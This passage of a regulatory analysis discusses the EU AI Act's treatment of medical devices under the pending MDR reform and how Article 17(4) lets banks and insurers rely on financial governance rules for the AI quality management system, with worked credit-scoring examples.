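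The question remained open because COM(2025) 1023, which the Commission published in December 2025, contains the same move. Its Article 4, reproduced by the German Medical Association (2026), deletes the MDR and IVDR entries (points 11 and 12) from Section A and adds both regulations to Section B. The legislators will at least have to change the numbering, because the text lists the MDR as point 21 of Section B and the Omnibus has since given that number to machinery.

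The replacement rules for devices look weaker than those for machinery. In the recital printed by CPME (2026), the Standing Committee of European Doctors, the Commission "may" lay down AI requirements for devices "where needed", taking into account Section 2 of the Act's chapter on high-risk AI. For machinery, the Commission must do so by a deadline. Section 2 does not include Article 17, so the Commission could comply with this recital without adding AI elements to the device QMS. The MDR would still require a QMS, but Article 17's detailed duties, such as those on data management, might not return.

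Doctors and patient advocates have objected to the gap this could leave. The German Medical Association wants the move to wait until specific rules for AI devices have taken effect, because it expects legal uncertainty and lower patient safety in the meantime. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), responding to Parliament's version of the Omnibus, warned that AI devices would keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. This is accurate for the AI Act, whose classification rule still applies to Section B products, but it gives little weight to the controls in the MDR. The German Medical Association's condition seems more useful, because it would allow a single set of rules without a period in which the AI-specific ones are missing.

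The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's technical inspection companies, opposes the move. In September 2026, as EU health ministers met in Dublin, its *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) warned of a "Sektor-Exit", meaning that the MDR reform would be used to take devices out of the AI Act. Some of its members are notified bodies, which earn money from audits and so have a commercial interest in thorough ones. But they would keep their MDR work either way, and the move would spare them a second designation, so self-interest does not fully explain the objection.

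The association also has a point about the rest of the reform. The independent consultant Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform* that COM(2025) 1023 would relax the classification rules for certain devices and end the fixed five-year cycle of recertification. If the reform put some AI software into class I, that software would normally no longer need a notified body, so it would escape the high-risk rules even if devices stayed in Section A. The Commission carried out no impact assessment for the proposal because, according to the Council of the European Union (2026), the basic features of the existing legislation would not change. That reason is hard to accept for the AI provisions, which would change the law that governs AI in devices.

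### The committee vote of 3 December 2026

Parliament's public health committee (SANT) adopted its position on the reform on 3 December 2026, with the German conservative Oliver Schenk as rapporteur. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee largely kept the Commission's proposal.

The reactions suggest that it also kept the move to Section B, or something close to it. The TÜV-Verband warned the same day that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. *MDR-Reform*, from the industry association Pharma Deutschland, welcomed important improvements in how device law and the AI Act work together. The potential savings of €3.3 billion a year in its headline are for the MDR reform, not for the AI provisions alone.

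For device makers, the most important details of the adopted text are whether the move would take effect at once or only when replacement rules are in force, and whether those rules must cover quality management, as they must for machinery.

The vote did not change the law. The full Parliament still has to back the committee's position, either in a vote or by raising no objection. Parliament and the Council must then agree on one text, adopt it formally and publish it in the Official Journal. If the reform applies before 2 August 2028, Article 17 may never apply directly to medical devices. Otherwise, manufacturers will have to comply with Article 17 from that date until the reform applies.

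A device maker can limit the risk by starting with the AI elements that also help it meet the MDR, such as design controls and performance monitoring. But notified bodies must apply for an AI designation by January 2028, possibly before they know whether they will need it for devices.

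## How far do bank and insurer governance rules replace the AI quality system?

Banks and insurers must add far less to their existing arrangements than device makers do. A financial institution that complies with the internal governance rules of EU financial services law needs to add only three of the thirteen QMS elements in Article 17(1): risk management, post-market monitoring and serious incident reporting. It also needs no notified body. But the concession covers only the QMS, so the AI system itself must still meet Articles 9 to 15. The governance rules are little help with managing training data or testing a particular model.

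### Which institutions and which AI systems

The AI Act does not define "financial institution". Article 17(4) applies to providers whose internal governance is subject to EU financial services law. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 158* lists the main groups: banks, insurers and reinsurers, insurance holding companies and insurance intermediaries. Other firms qualify if they meet the same governance test. A credit reference agency usually does not, so it would need a full QMS for a scoring model it develops. It is less clear whether a lender qualifies if financial law regulates only its dealings with consumers.

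The two most relevant uses in Annex III are evaluating people's creditworthiness or establishing their credit score (point 5(b)), and risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance (point 5(c)). The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not.

| | High-risk | Not high-risk |
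|---|---|---|
| Lending | Scoring people who apply for mortgages or consumer loans | Assessing companies, valuing collateral, monitoring existing loans, detecting fraud |
| Insurance | Accepting or pricing life, health and long-term care cover | Pricing motor or home cover, handling health insurance claims |

Banks also use models to calculate how much capital they must hold against their loans. Under the draft guidelines, a model that does only this is not high-risk, but one that also scores applicants is. If a separate scoring system uses the capital model's output, only the scoring system is high-risk.

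### What "deemed to be fulfilled" means

For the other ten elements, compliance with the governance rules is enough. This is stronger than a presumption of conformity, which an authority can disprove. An authority could not fault a bank under Article 17 merely for having no written procedure for design verification. It could argue that the bank breaks its governance rules, and Article 17(4) would not protect the bank if that were true. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, also reads Article 17(4) as adding no QMS requirements for compliant institutions apart from the three exceptions.

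How much a bank must do to comply is less certain. The binding articles are general, and most of the detail on models is in guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA). These guidelines are not law, but banks must make every effort to follow them. A bank that ignored them could argue that it still met the condition in Article 17(4), but relying on that argument would be unwise.

The paragraph ends with an instruction that harmonised standards "shall be taken into account" (consolidated text, European Commission's AI Act Service Desk). A sensible reading is that EN 18286 helps to show what the governance rules should achieve when a bank applies them to AI. The instruction cannot mean that banks must follow the standard in full, because the standard is voluntary and such a requirement would make the concession pointless. A bank could compare its procedures with EN 18286, close the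 gaps that affect its AI system and record why it left the others. CMS says the draft turns Article 17 into controls that organisations can implement and audit, so internal auditors could use the standard as a checklist.

### Why three elements stay outside

Recital 158 describes the concession as "limited" and intended to avoid overlaps. It does not explain the three exceptions, but these are areas where financial law and the AI Act protect different people. A bank's risk management mainly protects the bank, its depositors and financial stability. If the bank's scoring model rejects people who would have repaid, the bank loses some business but is no less safe. The applicants may lose the chance to buy a home, and if the errors fall mainly on one ethnic group, the bank may be discriminating. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider to manage those risks too.

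Incident reporting differs in a similar way. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), Regulation (EU) 2022/2554, requires financial firms to report major IT incidents, such as outages and cyberattacks. If a scoring model discriminates without any IT fault, DORA would not require a report. The discrimination could still be a serious incident under the AI Act, which covers breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights. Where other EU law has equivalent reporting duties, Article 73(9) limits AI Act reports to these breaches. This limit would make little difference to credit scoring, where a breach of rights is the most likely kind of serious incident.

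Institutions do not have to build three separate systems. Article 9(10) lets them combine AI risk management with their existing risk processes, and Article 72(4) lets them do the same with post-market monitoring if the level of protection is equivalent.

### Self-assessment and financial supervisors

Article 43(2) requires providers of credit-scoring and insurance AI to use "internal control", which means they check their own QMS and technical documentation against the Act and then sign a declaration of conformity. They do not need a notified body, so the shortage of these bodies that worries device makers does not affect them.

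Under the Act, financial supervisors normally act as market surveillance authorities for AI that financial institutions provide or use in their financial services, although a member state can choose another authority. These authorities check AI systems after they are on the market or in use. banking.vision's *High-risk AI in banking* reports that Germany's financial supervisor, BaFin, has taken on this role. The Omnibus gave the AI Office exclusive power over some systems built on general-purpose AI models, but the amended Article 75(1) leaves financial institutions' systems with their usual supervisors.

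The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises the governance of the largest banks in the euro area, but the ECB (2026) stated in an opinion of 13 March that conformity assessment and enforcement of the AI Act are not part of its mandate. A national authority enforces the Act and must report relevant information to the ECB. That authority may therefore have to decide whether a bank meets Article 17(4), even though the ECB knows the bank's governance best. The article does not settle whose view prevails.

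### Where the governance rules match and where they are thin

Article 74 of the Capital Requirements Directive (CRD) requires banks to have clear lines of responsibility, processes for managing risk and adequate internal controls. The EBA's guidelines on internal governance explain these requirements in more detail, and its guidelines on loan origination include a section on automated credit models. Article 41 of the Solvency II Directive places a similar general duty on insurers. DORA applies to both sectors. The table compares these rules with the ten elements that Article 17(4) of the AI Act treats as met.

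| Element in Article 17(1) | Main rules for banks | Main rules for insurers | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| (m) Responsibilities | CRD Article 74, internal governance guidelines | Solvency II Article 41 | Good |
| (k) Records | Internal governance and loan origination guidelines | Solvency II record-keeping rules | Good |
| (l) Resources and supply | DORA, internal governance guidelines | DORA, Solvency II outsourcing rules | Good |
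| (a) Compliance strategy | Compliance function | Compliance function | Partial: no AI conformity assessment |
| (j) Communication | Duties to supervisors and customers | Duties to supervisors and customers | Partial: not AI suppliers |
| (b), (c) Design and development | New product approval, DORA | Product approval, DORA | Partial: IT and product controls |
| (d) Testing | Loan origination guidelines, DORA | Product testing rules, DORA | Thin |
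| (e) Technical standards | No close equivalent | No close equivalent | Thin |
| (f) Data management | Loan origination guidelines | Solvency II data quality rules | Thin |

Financial governance rules match the AI quality system best in areas where financial supervisors have long experience. A bank's board already has to know who approves a major decision and who checks it independently. DORA also regulates contracts with IT suppliers in more detail than Article 17 does, including the right to audit suppliers and plans for leaving them.

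The financial rules cover data management much less thoroughly. Article 82 of Solvency II requires insurers to use complete, accurate and appropriate data, but only when calculating the money they set aside to pay their obligations to policyholders. The loan origination guidelines go further for banks, which should check the quality of a model's input data and prevent bias. But the guidelines do not cover the handling of training data from collection through labelling to storage, as point (f) does. Practice may lag behind even these rules. Linklaters' *EU authorities weigh up impact of AI regulation on financial services* reports that the ECB found only a few firms effectively adapting their data management standards to AI models.

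Neither the loan origination guidelines nor DORA requires a plan for testing a particular AI system before, during and after development, as point (d) does. Under the guidelines, banks should regularly assess a model's output, for example by comparing its predictions with what borrowers later did. DORA requires tests of whether IT systems can withstand failures and attacks. Banks that use their own models to calculate their capital requirements face stricter validation rules, but those rules mainly concern whether the model estimates losses correctly. They also don't apply to every scoring model.

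These gaps do not put a bank in breach of Article 17, but Article 10 still requires suitable training data and Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy. A bank without good procedures for data or accuracy would struggle to prove compliance in its technical documentation.

### What the EBA and EIOPA found

The EBA compared the AI Act with EU banking and payments law and reported its results in November 2025. According to Linklaters, the EBA focused on creditworthiness assessment and credit scoring, and explained in a letter to the Commission how financial services law already addresses key requirements of the Act. It found no significant contradictions and saw no immediate need for new guidelines, although it expected that combining the two sets of rules would take banks some work. It planned to support cooperation between the authorities involved and contribute to the AI Office's work in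 2026 and 2027.

The finding eases concerns about conflicts, but one set of rules can cover much less than another and still be compatible with it. The EBA also wrote many of the guidelines it was comparing with the Act. Because it decided not to revise them, banks have to work out for themselves how general rules on data and testing apply to AI.

The European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA) has given more practical advice for insurers, but only on AI systems that the Act neither prohibits nor classes as high-risk. Its *Opinion on AI governance and risk management* (2025), addressed to national supervisors in August, explains how existing insurance law applies to these systems. It covers motor insurance pricing, for example, but not the life and health insurance pricing for which insurers need Article 17(4).

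Life and health insurers can still learn from EIOPA's guidance, because the insurance laws it interprets apply to all AI. EIOPA applies the Solvency II standard of complete, accurate and appropriate data to the data that insurers use to train and test AI. It asks insurers to keep records that would let others reproduce the model. Insurers also remain responsible for AI they buy. If a supplier withholds details to protect its intellectual property, they should compensate with contract clauses, external audits or their own tests. EIOPA says its guidance explains existing law and adds no new requirements. That supports the idea behind Article 17(4), but it also shows that general rules need a lot of interpretation by supervisors before they cover AI.

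In August 2027, two years after publishing the opinion, EIOPA plans to review how supervisors are applying it. Its main follow-up in 2026 concerned which models should be high-risk. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) welcomed a letter of 13 April in which EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, asked the EU institutions for targeted clarifications of the AI Act. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU's AI Act* (2026) summarises the argument that generalised linear models, in use since the 1980s, are not autonomous. These models combine factors such as age and smoking using weights that an actuary can inspect.

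EIOPA raised the point again in July, when its *Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs* (2026) asked the Commission to exclude generalised linear models and generalised additive models, a more flexible relative, from the high-risk class. The argument about autonomy has some force, because the Act's definition of an AI system includes autonomy and the Omnibus left that definition unchanged. The models' age is a weaker reason, because an old and transparent model can still discriminate. If the Commission agreed, insurers would not need an Article 17 QMS for these models. The decision also matters to banks, because many traditional credit scorecards use logistic regression, a generalised linear model.

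### A bank that builds its own credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank develops a model that combines hundreds of decision trees to score applicants for personal loans. The model is high-risk, and the bank is its provider because it puts the model into service under its own name. If the bank does so after the rules start to apply on 2 December 2027, it needs the three remaining QMS elements from the first day.

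The bank extends its existing risk management process to cover harm to applicants. It might find that the model scores recent immigrants too low because they have short credit histories in the country. Banks often have no ethnicity data to check for such bias. The new Article 4a, in the Omnibus text published by the Future of Life Institute, lets providers use sensitive data to detect and correct bias, but only where other data, such as synthetic data, would not be enough. The bank must also limit access to the sensitive data and delete it after correcting the bias.

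The usual reports on unpaid loans are not enough for post-market monitoring, because they cover only accepted applicants and cannot show how many rejected applicants would have repaid. The bank could also compare rejection rates between groups, review a sample of rejections by hand and track successful complaints. If it finds unlawful discrimination, its incident procedure must provide for reporting the case to the market surveillance authority as well as to its own managers.

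The bank can leave responsibilities, record-keeping and supplier contracts largely unchanged. It would be wise to write new procedures for training data and model testing, using EN 18286 as a guide, even though Article 17(4) does not require them. It then completes the internal control procedure without a notified body.

As with medical devices, a model already in service when the rules start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. Under the draft guidelines, if a bank also uses the model to calculate capital, the capital rules' definition of a "material change" is relevant to whether a design change is significant. While a bank waits for its supervisor to approve changes to an approved capital model, it can test them outside live use without putting the new version into service.

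### A software company that sells the same model

A software company selling this model to banks under its own name cannot use Article 17(4), because it is not a regulated financial institution. It needs all thirteen elements, including written procedures for design verification and data management. Like a bank, it can assess conformity through internal control, but the presumption of conformity from EN 18286 helps it more because it has no financial governance rules to rely on.

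This difference is hard to justify by risk, since the same model can harm the same applicants regardless of who built it. Continuous financial supervision is some reason to trust a bank's management with fewer AI-specific procedures, but it does not make up for weak rules on training data. Banks that buy the model may still ask the company for much of the same evidence, because they remain responsible to their supervisors for how they use it.

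If a bank puts its own name on a model it bought or substantially modifies it, the bank becomes the provider under Article 25 and can use Article 17(4). The software company is then no longer the provider of that system, but it must still give the bank the technical documentation, disclose known limitations and provide access for testing. It also needs its own QMS for the version it sells under its own name.
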